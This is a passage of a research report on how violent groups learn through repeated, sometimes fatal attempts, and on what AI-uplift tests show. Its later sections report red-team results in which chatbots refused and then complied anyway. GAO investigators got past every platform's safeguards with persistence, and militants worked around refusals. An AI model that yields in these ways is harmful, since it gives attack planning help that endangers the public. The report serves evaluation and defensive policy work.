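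Studies like these can show how successful groups learned, but not how often groups succeed. They also can't establish which habits made the difference. If the groups that collapsed also had training camps and specialist units, those did not set PIRA and Hezbollah apart. Jackson and colleagues mention a few poor learners but don't study any of them in detail. One was the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members and didn't learn what it needed to continue after its leaders were captured.

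The statistics have the same problem. Only 23% of Clauset and Gleditsch's 910 groups got past ten attacks, so the later part of the curve describes a minority. Suppose that 80 groups attack every 150 days and stop after five attacks, while another 20 groups attack every 20 days and continue. After the fifth attack, the median gap falls from 150 days to 20, even though no group has sped up. This effect could explain part of the real curve, though probably not all of it. Johnson and colleagues could likewise draw a curve for only about half the provinces, because the rest had too few fatal days.

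The 23% also doesn't measure how often groups succeed at learning, because some of the other groups were still young in 2008 and some may have given up violence. But it is a useful corrective to the case studies, because the typical violent group, unlike PIRA, carries out a few attacks and disappears from the record.

Failed attempts at a particular skill are even harder to find. Police collected samples of Aum's biological material in 1993, after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the subway two years later. Without that attack, the most extensive biological programme that any non-state group is known to have run might never have been discovered.

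The same selection bias affects the story of the trench jump. If another unit lost eighteen riders and then abandoned the idea, its former members would have had less reason to mention it, and journalists less reason to repeat it. One success after eighteen deaths shows that such training can work, but knowing whether it usually does would require a count of the failures.

### Do lessons outlast the people who learned them?

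Premise 4 is that survivors keep the lesson and pass it on. Two arrests in PIRA's history show how much this can vary. An American engineer was helping PIRA develop anti-aircraft missiles when the authorities arrested him, and the early results were lost. Gabriel Cleary, the group's director of engineering, went to prison after a failed 1987 attempt to import arms. During his five years there, PIRA kept introducing more effective mortars.

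The missile work depended on one man and wasn't finished. By 1987, many people had built, fired and repaired PIRA's mortars, so the group could lose its chief engineer and still improve them. A member's seniority mattered less than how many others had the same knowledge. An Israeli attack killed Hezbollah's leader in 1992, and a struggle for control followed, but the group did not become noticeably less capable.

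Aum is closer to the missile case. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on. This protected the secret, but it also let the police remove most of the cult's experience by arresting a few people.

Training programmes are the usual remedy, and all five of RAND's groups had some form of training. Manuals help with explicit knowledge, but the police may find them. Neither works well if the person with the experience is dead. Jackson and colleagues call suicide attacks an extreme example, because the attacker cannot return to teach, and a group that wants to improve needs other people to observe and remember. Likewise, only the onlookers could learn any lessons from ISWAP's fatal jumps.

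Nobody has measured how often lessons survive. Jackson and colleagues found that published work on violent groups concentrates on how they acquire knowledge, such as by buying weapons or recruiting experts. It contains much less on how they spread and store knowledge, and very little on how they interpret it, which is the process that matters most for premise 4.

The premise is plausible for a large group with territory, stable units and regular training, but doubtful for a small or hunted one. Boko Haram has existed for years, has held territory and has specialist units, so it could probably preserve a lesson if its commanders thought it worthwhile.

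Chatbots make it easier for a group to recover some of the knowledge it loses when members die. If everyone who knew the general advice about jumping a trench is dead, the next commander can ask a chatbot again. But the chatbot won't be able to supply what ISWAP learned from its own eighteen deaths about those motorcycles and that kind of trench unless someone who was there has recorded it or types it in.

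## Casualty tolerance: who bears the losses and what the group loses with them

Premise 3, that the group can bear its failures, depends on who dies as well as how many. A group that cancels a deadly training course after the first death can't preserve the course's lessons.

### From voters to commanders

Political scientists use "casualty tolerance" to mean the number of military deaths a public will accept in a war. In *Success Matters*, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) studied American polls on the Iraq war and found that tolerance depended on whether people believed the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they believed it would succeed. In a companion paper, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler also found that expected success was the key to casualty tolerance, but that the belief that the war had been right mattered more for how people voted.

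Other researchers have asked why weak countries and rebel movements sometimes defeat much stronger enemies. In the 1970s Steven Rosen argued that a side's power includes its willingness to suffer as well as its ability to do harm, and Andrew Mack argued that big countries lose small wars when their political will gives out. But in the formal model in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024), the strong side attacks because it hopes to crush the weak one in the first battle. A weak side that can't survive that battle gains nothing from being willing to endure a long war.

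The finding about expected success probably applies to training too, although in training a few commanders decide whether to continue, outsiders may never hear of the deaths, and the group gets only a skill in return. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that his men can learn a skill, and that if they can, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the first ten attempts fail, he should lower the 50% to about 26%, and after twenty failures to about 11%. A single success would show that they can learn it. A group might therefore accept eighteen deaths if a few riders have already landed the jump, but give up after ten if nobody has.

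Trust in a chatbot could lead a commander to keep trying for longer. If its instructions initially make him 90% sure that his men can learn the skill, he should still think the chance is about 52% after twenty failures. He would accept more deaths than a commander without the chatbot, even if the instructions were useless.

### What makes a group accept deaths in practice

A group with many recruits can replace the dead more easily, but it may also lose more people because it has too few instructors. Kowalski's *Micro-Patterns of Violence*, a study of the Provisional IRA's first ten years, quotes Joe Cahill, one of the group's founders, on the many people who volunteered in 1969 and 1970. For many of them, he said, "their first training with weapons was when they went out to fire them." Seán Mac Stiofáin, a former chief of staff, recalled a more orderly organisation that put recruits in Derry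 on a waiting list. Kowalski thinks that experiences varied but that Cahill describes the early 1970s more fairly.

Coercion lets commanders risk people who would never volunteer. According to the Fund for Peace (2016), the civilians who carried out Boko Haram's suicide bombings were often among the most vulnerable, or had little hope that society would accept them again. The group used many women and girls, some of whom it had kidnapped. A defector told Hilary Matfess that "using women allows you to save your men" (Warner and Matfess, *Exploding Stereotypes*, 2017). His commanders evidently tolerated some people's deaths more readily than others'.

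People under coercion also leave when they can. Amina, a teenager kidnapped by Boko Haram, told her captors she was too frightened to set off her bomb. They sent her anyway, with another girl, and Amina gave herself up to the authorities. A man forced to jump a trench has a strong reason to learn, since it may save his life, but he has less reason to tell his commanders honestly what went wrong and a good reason to desert before the next attempt.

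Belief can make people willing to die in an attack, but they may be less willing to die rehearsing one. In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, Benmelech and Berrebi (2007) list honour, recognition and rewards for other people among the benefits that attract bombers, and expect these benefits to grow with the impact of the attack. By that logic, someone who dies while practising earns much less of them. A group can still choose to honour such deaths. In 1970 PIRA members accidentally shot Henry McIlhone, a civilian who was fighting beside them, and the organisation put him on its roll of honour.

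Secrecy usually lowers casualty tolerance, because a secretive group has fewer people to lose and takes longer to find replacements it can trust. *Who Were the Volunteers?* (Gill and Horgan, 2019), which draws on data about 1,240 former PIRA members, reports that the PIRA reorganised in the late 1970s and began to value secrecy and discipline above numbers. A fatal accident is also harder to hide in a terraced street in Belfast than in countryside that the group controls.

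### People a group can spare and people it can't

A group's tolerance for losing foot soldiers is weak evidence of its tolerance for losing specialists. If it takes two weeks to prepare a new rider and two years to train a new bomb-maker, replacing one bomb-maker takes as much training time as replacing 52 riders. That helps explain why ISWAP might accept deaths among its riders but want accurate advice for its bomb-makers.

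Kowalski gives examples of how much one person can matter. A single good marksman could speed up the PIRA's sniping campaign, and one new idea about weapons or tactics could change the direction of the conflict. One of the group's gunmen shot so well that in August 1971 newspapers speculated it had hired a foreign mercenary.

This seriously limits the general claim. Groups can most easily accept deaths when teaching foot soldiers fairly simple physical skills, where a lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle. For harder skills, the people best able to interpret a failure are those with some technical knowledge, and if they have to be close to the experiment, the group risks losing the people it needs most.

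A lone attacker has no casualty tolerance in this sense. He may be willing to die, but one fatal failure ends the project. Suppose a skill takes twenty attempts to learn and each attempt carries a 5% risk of death. A lone attacker has a 36% chance of surviving all twenty. Each member of a group faces the same odds, so the group needs about three recruits for every one who completes the training.

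If the risk is 20% per attempt, the lone attacker's chance of success falls to about 1%, and the group needs about 87 recruits for each success. A group can therefore complete training that would stop almost any individual, but a moderate increase in danger can use up even a large group's recruits.

### Suicide bombers who killed only themselves

Boko Haram's suicide bombings show that a group can lose hundreds of people at one task without getting steadily better at it. Warner and Matfess counted 434 bombers in 238 attacks between April 2011 and June 2017. At least 56% were female, and press reports identified at least 81 as children or teenagers.

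Many of the attacks failed. In 55 cases the explosion killed only the bomber. Another 85 bombers never set off their explosives, because the device failed, they surrendered, or soldiers, police or vigilantes stopped them. The average number of people each bomber killed fell from 8.6 in 2014 to 6.4 in 2015, 3.5 in 2016 and 0.8 in the first half of 2017.

Boko Haram also kept sending bombers in pairs and groups, although these bombers killed an average of 2.9 people each, compared with 8.5 for those who went alone. Warner and Matfess think one reason for pairing them was to make frightened bombers go through with the attack. If so, commanders may have known that pairs killed fewer people per bomber and used them anyway, because some bombers would not have acted alone.

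The group may still have learned something even though deaths fell. Any learning had to happen among the people who trained and sent the bombers, and defenders were learning too. Vigilantes in Borno State reportedly received training in dealing with bombs because they encountered bombs so often. Some bombers were also trying to assassinate one person, and others may have served the group's purpose by causing fear. Warner and Matfess's figures come from English-language press reports, which would have missed some attacks in remote areas.

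They suggest that young bombers with little education kill fewer people, although in their data children had a higher casualty rate than adults. But a defector gave a plausible reason why inexperience mattered, saying that bombers who didn't know an area often blew themselves up in front of the first people they saw.

People in the city of Maiduguri told Matfess in 2017 that Boko Haram also sometimes enlisted engineers and chemists who were not members, often from local universities. They did not explain what these specialists did. Still, this recruitment, like the shortage of experts that former members described to Juelich, suggests that the group could not make up for missing expertise just by accepting losses.

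Benmelech and Berrebi's study of Palestinian suicide bombers is better evidence that the attacker's own abilities matter. It used Israeli security reports on 148 bombers between 2000 and 2005, of whom 42 failed or were "caught", a category that includes people who panicked, backed out, looked suspicious or could not set off their explosives.

Of those 42, 7% had gone beyond high school, compared with 23% of the other 106. They were also younger, averaging 18.8 years old compared with 22.0. In a statistical model that included both age and education, an extra year of age was associated with a 5-percentage-point lower chance of failure, and higher education with a 16-point lower chance.

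The education result is based on very few people, since 7% of 42 is three. Benmelech and Berrebi also can't rule out that the organisations gave older and more educated bombers missions that were less likely to fail. This explanation is less likely because their results were similar when they allowed for the target's importance and its distance from the bomber's home.

The organisations seem to have thought that a bomber's ability mattered, even though they had already decided that the bomber would die. Benmelech and Berrebi estimate that the organisations were 28 percentage points more likely to send a 25-year-old than an 18-year-old to a large city.

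The Palestinian record also shows some evidence of improvement. The average attack killed 2.8 people in 2001, 3.9 in 2002 and 5.6 in 2003, but only 1.2 in 2005. The organisers may have learned how to choose targets and prepare bombers, or they may have been attacking easier targets until the defences improved. Neither the rise nor Boko Haram's decline shows that the organisers learned from the bombers' deaths.

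### The Provisional IRA's accidents

The PIRA is closer to the situation in premise 3, because its members were usually trying to survive. British soldiers used the term "own goal" for a bomb that killed the people making or planting it. Kowalski, who also applies the term to accidental shootings, finds that most of the republican paramilitaries the PIRA killed in the 1970s were its own members, who died through mistakes in preparing or carrying out attacks.

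She cites a count of 90 republicans killed by their own devices between 1969 and 1980. The Independent's *Terrorists killed by their own devices* (1996) put the IRA's losses from premature explosions and accidental shootings at about 120 in the conflict up to then. The two counts cover different deaths, because the first includes other republican groups and the second includes accidental shootings. CAIN, an online archive of the conflict, excludes accidental shootings from its index of deaths. Still, the figures suggest that most of the deaths came in the first twelve years.

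By this measure, ISWAP's reported losses were very high. The eighteen deaths in one training course equal a fifth of the number of republicans killed by their own devices in those twelve years.

Few of the PIRA accidents that Kowalski describes happened during training. One did, on 4 April 1971, when someone accidentally shot Tony Henderson at a training camp near Portlaoise in the Republic of Ireland. Other members died while making bombs, moving them or firing at soldiers. In the 1970s PIRA members accidentally shot seven of their comrades, including 15-year-old Michael McGee. Much of the group's dangerous practice therefore took place during real operations, where beginners had to learn a skill while carrying out an attack.

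Kowalski's yearly figures combine PIRA members who died through their own side's mistakes with civilians whom the group killed unintentionally. They peaked in 1972 and generally fell afterwards. On 9 March 1972 a bomb killed four members who were assembling it in a house in west Belfast, and on 28 May another killed four members and four civilians in the east of the city.

Some of the fall would have happened even if the PIRA had learned nothing, because the number of explosions also fell after 1972. Measuring how much safer the work became would require the number of accidents per bomb made, including bombs that were never used, and nobody seems to have that figure.

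#### Training, specialists and safer bombs

The PIRA held training camps in the Republic and ran specialist courses for promising members, including a sniping course from the summer of 1971. An intelligence report in January 1973 judged that the courses had become more sophisticated but that members couldn't apply what they were taught. They learned effectively only "by working with an expert or by slowly learning the hard way".

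This is unusually direct support for the idea that experience can replace an instructor. It also shows that learning by experience causes more casualties than instruction, since according to the report, members were blowing themselves up because they knew too little about explosives.

The PIRA's engineering department designed and built weapons, then taught other members to use them, so members did not all have to learn from their own mistakes. John Crawley, who joined in 1980 after serving in the US Marines, thought the explosives training was good because the organisation had developed the devices itself and knew them thoroughly. He had a much lower opinion of its firearms training, where instructors had less experience and members used many different guns.

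With this division of labour, most members only needed to know how to use a finished device without killing themselves, while a few engineers could concentrate on improving the design. Better equipment and other people's expertise made up for part of what the members didn't know, so the group needed far fewer dangerous attempts.

The sources disagree about when safer designs made a difference. Kowalski reports that one safety feature became standard during 1971, but accidental deaths peaked in 1972. The Independent dates the dramatic improvement to the late 1970s, when the group learned to build in more protection. Perhaps the early change helped, but too many inexperienced people were handling too many bombs for deaths to fall. Deaths declined after 1972, probably because equipment improved, members were more experienced and there were fewer explosions.

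Accidents were rare by the 1990s but still happened. In November 1991 Patricia Black, aged 18, and Frank Ryan, aged 26, died in St Albans while trying to attack a military band. Ryan had been a member for less than a year. The organisation had more than twenty years of experience by then, but two inexperienced people could still make a fatal mistake.

### Did it learn because it tolerated the deaths?

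Tolerance for casualties arguably helped the PIRA survive its worst years. A group that could not accept accidental deaths might have abandoned bombing after the first few explosions, before it had any experienced engineers. Because the PIRA continued, its members had time to find out what was dangerous and its engineers had more failures to study. Tolerance may have been necessary for this learning, although another group might have bought safer equipment or hired a good instructor instead.

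Most of what the PIRA then did was meant to stop it losing people. It trained recruits, gave dangerous work to specialists and made its devices safer. Kowalski argues that it usually planned operations to hit the target, avoid unintended victims and let its own members escape. An organisation that didn't care about its members' lives would have had less reason to make these changes.

Even if its leaders had cared little about each volunteer, the PIRA would have had some reason to make its bombs safer, because a bomb that kills its maker also fails to reach its target. The improvements therefore don't prove that the leaders cared much. In a suicide bombing, by contrast, the organisation plans for its member to die, so the death doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, and the organisation has to look elsewhere for reasons to change.

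The most plausible answer is that the PIRA kept going because it tolerated casualties, and improved because it was unwilling to keep losing people. A group needs enough of both attitudes to learn.

Many of the deaths also taught the organisation nothing new. In December 1974 Brian Fox, a PIRA member on active service in England, accidentally killed himself with a revolver. The coroner attributed his death to a lack of "elementary knowledge" of the weapon. This knowledge was ordinary and easy to put into words. A competent instructor could have taught it to him in a minute, and a chatbot probably could have too, if he had thought to ask.

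Crawley recalled that the PIRA seldom held reviews after operations and that its leaders often missed the chance to learn from past mistakes. Kowalski finds examples of reviews, including an investigation after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and she accepts that accidents drove the development of new bombs and mortars. Her evidence fits an organisation whose engineers learned more from failure than its leaders did.

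### What a group loses with its dead

A fatal accident can destroy the information that would have explained it. Kowalski notes that some explosions were so violent that it was hard to tell how many people had died, let alone which mistake had killed them. By contrast, Jack McCabe, who was fatally injured by an explosion in a Dublin garage in December 1971, reportedly lived long enough to tell his comrades what he had done wrong.

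One accident can kill everyone working on a bomb. The explosion in west Belfast on 9 March 1972 killed all four people whom Kowalski names as making the bomb, and the group lost any knowledge that only they shared. A group can reduce this risk by keeping more people away from the experiment, but those people may see less of what went wrong.

Survivors may become more cautious after an accident. That helps the group if they correct a dangerous habit, but not if they avoid the work altogether or blame the wrong cause. Mumford (2015), in *How terrorist groups ‘learn’*, counts learning a wrong lesson as learning, so under his definition a group can learn from a death without getting better at the task.

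A group may also react to a member's death with anger instead of caution. When James McDade died in November 1974 while planting a bomb in Coventry, the local IRA responded with the Birmingham pub bombings, according to The Independent. It does not seem to have slowed down to review its methods.

Accidents also harm a group that depends on local support. An explosion in a house reveals the site to the police and may kill neighbours. The east Belfast explosion in May 1972 killed as many civilians as PIRA members.

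Studying a mistake can also expose a group. In November 1973 a PIRA member's stray bullet killed a civilian, John Lundy, during a gunfight with soldiers in Belfast. The PIRA investigated and wrote a report, which turned up in the attic of a local bar in June 1976 and played a critical part in convicting one of the gunmen. Writing nothing down would have given the police less evidence, but the PIRA would have had to rely on the memories of people who might soon be in prison or dead.

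## What tests of AI uplift measure and what they have found

Researchers test AI uplift in three ways. Some grade a chatbot's answers, some ask experts whether a plan would work, and a few compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

These tests mostly bear on premise 1, that AI gives a group a better starting point. The most alarming results come from tests of answers and plans. In the largest laboratory trial, where people had to do the work themselves, AI made much less difference.

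### Tests of answers

The first benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse appeared in July 2026. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and several Chinese models, with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. The organisation judged that around a third of the responses (32%, according to DW) gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what someone could easily find by searching the web.

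Tech Against Terrorism graded the responses itself. For a baseline, it had software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. This comparison is a strength, since red-teaming leaves it out. But it only compares text, and nobody tried to follow the chatbot's answer or the search results. A response that is better than a web search result may still be worse than what a veteran bomb-maker could tell a recruit.

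Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up, and the test covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. The organisation therefore calls its result a floor and argues that the real risk is higher. People can probably get more out of a chatbot than the test found, because someone who gets a refusal can ask again. But the result isn't necessarily a floor for uplift, because a group may already know what the chatbot tells it or be unable to use the information.

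The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then gave the content anyway, so judging them by their opening words would make them look safer than they were. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third in some other categories. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, compliance ranged from 17% to 42%.

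The user's stated reason doesn't change what information a model has, so that gap reflects how readily it helps. In a starker example from an October update, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 97 out of 100 for safety, while a version without its safeguards scored about 3, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Removing the safeguards added no information to the model. A low safety score is direct evidence only that a model will help, but Premise 1 also requires its answers to be correct.

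By October, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five had failed, which sounded worse than the July headline. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model with a 1% chance of giving such an answer to each of 100 requests would refuse almost all of them but still have a 63% chance of failing the test.

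A strict rule makes sense for developers, since one useful answer may be all an attacker needs. But it also means that comparing the two headline figures can't show whether models are getting worse, because July's is a share of responses and October's is a share of models.

The Express Tribune also reports that the researchers found no evidence of terrorist groups using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. But former Boko Haram members described using well-known commercial chatbots, so the lack of evidence may be due more to the difficulty of detecting such use from outside than to its rarity.

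Other tests have assumed a less capable attacker. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried gave some help, and only Claude consistently discouraged them, in 76% of its responses. For a lonely teenager, encouragement may matter as much as instructions, but it would matter much less to an ISWAP commander, who already had plenty of it.

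### Tests of plans

In spring 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for complete attack plans. With experts' help, they chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

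GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely check. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO said in an interview that the experts confirmed the bombs would have gone off and the attacks on the grid would have had an effect.

Nobody carried out a plan. GAO concluded that its staff "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans, which is a large assumption. An expert who reads a plan can judge whether the method is sound, but not whether the people holding it could follow it without blowing themselves up, attracting the police or losing their nerve.

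#### Hours instead of months

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours, work that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. If so, the weak version of premise 5, that the group got there sooner, looks sound for planning.

The estimate of weeks or months is a judgement, because no second team tried to write the same plans without AI. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff were professional investigators who could consult experts. Someone without that experience or help might take longer or fail to notice a bad plan.

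The value of a faster plan depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose a group needs six weeks to plan an operation and six months to practise it. If a chatbot cuts the planning to one day, the whole project is less than a fifth shorter. The proportional saving is much larger for attacks that need hardly any practice, but tolerating deaths in training adds least to those attacks.

#### Persistence that costs nothing

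Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but with patience GAO's staff got past the safeguards each time. FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, whose representatives said a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that this almost showed off the safeguards, but that GAO still got what it wanted.

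The trial and error here is in extracting an answer, and a failed attempt wasted a few minutes of typing or lost the user an account. A cautious person can do this as well as a reckless one, so casualty tolerance gives a group no advantage until someone has to act on the plan.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. Its objection is reasonable because each platform faced only one scenario, and one success apiece isn't enough to tell which of the four is safest.

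### Trials that compare people with and without AI

In 2024, RAND published an early trial of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Small teams playing attackers had up to seven weeks to plan one, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans' viability and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The chatbots were much weaker than today's, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

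Later written trials found more uplift. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025 by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, though the groups were small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, and novices with AI outperformed both novices without it and experts.

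Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether such results would carry over to laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

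#### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the new trial in the summer of 2025. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to have access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques.

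The participants came for 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody told them how to use the equipment or which materials to choose. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The organisers arranged for the models to run without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were much less of an obstacle than they had been for GAO.

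The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The ratio from the first section, $U$, is therefore 0.79, which would mean that AI made success slightly less likely. But there were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

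Almost everyone had expected more successes and a bigger gap:

| Completion of the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. The low success rate made the trial less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had intended. If AI had really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time, rising to about 73% for a tripling. The main result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

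#### A head start, but no more finishers

The other results are more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

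Hong and colleagues then combined the task results in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

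People with AI started more tasks and got further into them than the internet group, which supports premise 1 for novices whose alternative is the web. But after eight weeks there was no sign that more of them had finished the core tasks. With more time, more of the AI group might have finished, or the internet group might have caught up.

The AI group did worse than the internet group on only one step, the last step of a task that involved assembling DNA. The chatbots often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

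Participants could have samples from that task checked every day, with results within 24 hours, so they could quickly find out that something was wrong. This feedback did not give the AI group an advantage in finishing the task, perhaps because neither the participants nor the chatbots could tell which piece of advice was wrong.

#### What unlimited attempts achieved

The trial is also a test of repeated attempts without an expert. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with unlimited attempts. This suggests that persistence can't easily replace expertise in long laboratory work.

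An armed group might see the same numbers differently, because it doesn't need every recruit to succeed. It may need only one competent person, and the internet group produced five without any AI. An armed group that could put 76 novices through a course like this would have had a fair chance of finding someone capable, and the chatbots would not have increased the number who succeeded.

That reading needs heavy qualification because the participants did not have to find the materials, set up the laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, and the organisers simplified some tasks. The participants also had to work alone, whereas members of an armed group could share what they had learned.

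The trial dates from mid-2025. Models at the end of 2026 are much more capable, and people are more used to working with them. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case.

### Why written tests and hands-on trials disagree

Experts usually write benchmark questions, whereas novices may leave out important details when they question an AI, or fail to spot a bad reply. Hong and colleagues think this could explain why trained researchers seem to benefit a lot from AI in studies where novices benefit less.

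The participants sent the chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown a chatbot what a beginner couldn't describe. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. More training might have helped, in which case the trial underestimates what practised users could do.

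Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are scored and how many people the trial tested. A benchmark gives credit for every right answer, while the trial's main measure gave credit only to people who completed all three core tasks. Suppose each task has a 40% chance of success and AI raises it to 44%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 8.5%, a relative gain of a third. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, so one with 77 people in the AI group would usually miss it.

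The written and hands-on results can therefore all be right. A chatbot may answer better than most experts and help a novice write a much better plan, yet do little for the novice's chances of finishing the work. How far these results support premise 1 depends on the task. The written tests are a fair guide to work that ends in a document, such as choosing a route or summarising what an army unit usually does. The hands-on trial is a better guide to tasks such as assembling a device or jumping a trench, and its best estimate of the benefit is modest and uncertain.

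These tests compared AI only with the web. Boko Haram also had trainers and veterans, so the tests may overstate what AI added for the group. But some camps may have had poor internet access and nobody who knew the subject, and in those camps the chatbot would have added more than it did for students in Massachusetts.

### The attacker each test imagines

A result applies most directly to people who resemble the test's stand-in for an attacker, and the stand-ins differ a lot.

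| Test | Stand-in for the attacker | Time | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | Someone who asks a single question | One message | A refusal |
| GAO | Government investigators | Under 12 hours per platform | A refusal or a suspended account |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | A novice at a computer | Up to 13 hours | A wrong answer |
| Hong and colleagues | A novice alone in a laboratory | 156 hours over eight weeks | Time and materials |

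The laboratory trial simulates the most patient attacker, but an unusual one. Its novices had a well-equipped laboratory, which would be expensive to set up, but they had no colleagues and could not hire anyone. Real groups with that much money usually spend some of it on people. ISWAP had plenty of people but nothing like a modern laboratory.

AI companies also consider particular kinds of attacker when they decide how much protection a model needs. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold covered help for state programmes with moderate resources and teams of experts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a similar criterion, whether a model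 could help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 referred to an actor with few resources.

OpenAI's version also fixed a baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. This keeps a new model from seeming harmless just because last year's model was nearly as good. But a baseline of tools leaves out human trainers.

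These definitions specify skill or resources, and Anthropic's covers groups as well as individuals. None specifies a number of people, a length of time, a budget, how many failures the attacker can withstand, or how much physical danger its members will accept. Two groups with the same education and money would count as the same kind of actor, even if one would stop after its first death and the other would continue after its eighteenth.

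They also concern weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. A better way to cross a trench or a smaller raiding party that loses fewer men would fall far below that threshold. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on these weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that misbehave, and give too little attention to what terrorists already do with AI. Tech Against Terrorism similarly argues that governments treat terrorism as a secondary concern when they review new models.

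AI companies can reasonably defend their focus on biological threats, because a pandemic could kill millions and a raid on an army base might kill dozens. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users. A chatbot that refused to discuss motorcycle jumps, for example, would frustrate many stunt riders and do very little to improve security. But a low score against a biological threshold is no evidence about how much a model helps an insurgency, and people who cite such scores as general reassurance are overstating what the tests show.

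ISWAP's commanders and specialists consulted the chatbot while its ordinary fighters rode the motorcycles, so the group isn't a single actor with a single level of skill. But in every trial described here, the same person read the advice and had to apply it.

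## How tests could allow for repeated attempts and losses

Juelich wants governments, AI companies and researchers to test the safeguards on AI systems against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", as HSToday quotes her. The former militants treated a refusal as something to work around, and a test that stops at the first refusal doesn't measure that.

A group can also attempt the physical task repeatedly. Published guidance on testing covers persistence, time and teamwork, but covers losses much less. The suggestions here about measuring losses are therefore untested inferences from that guidance and from the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

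### Describing the attacker first

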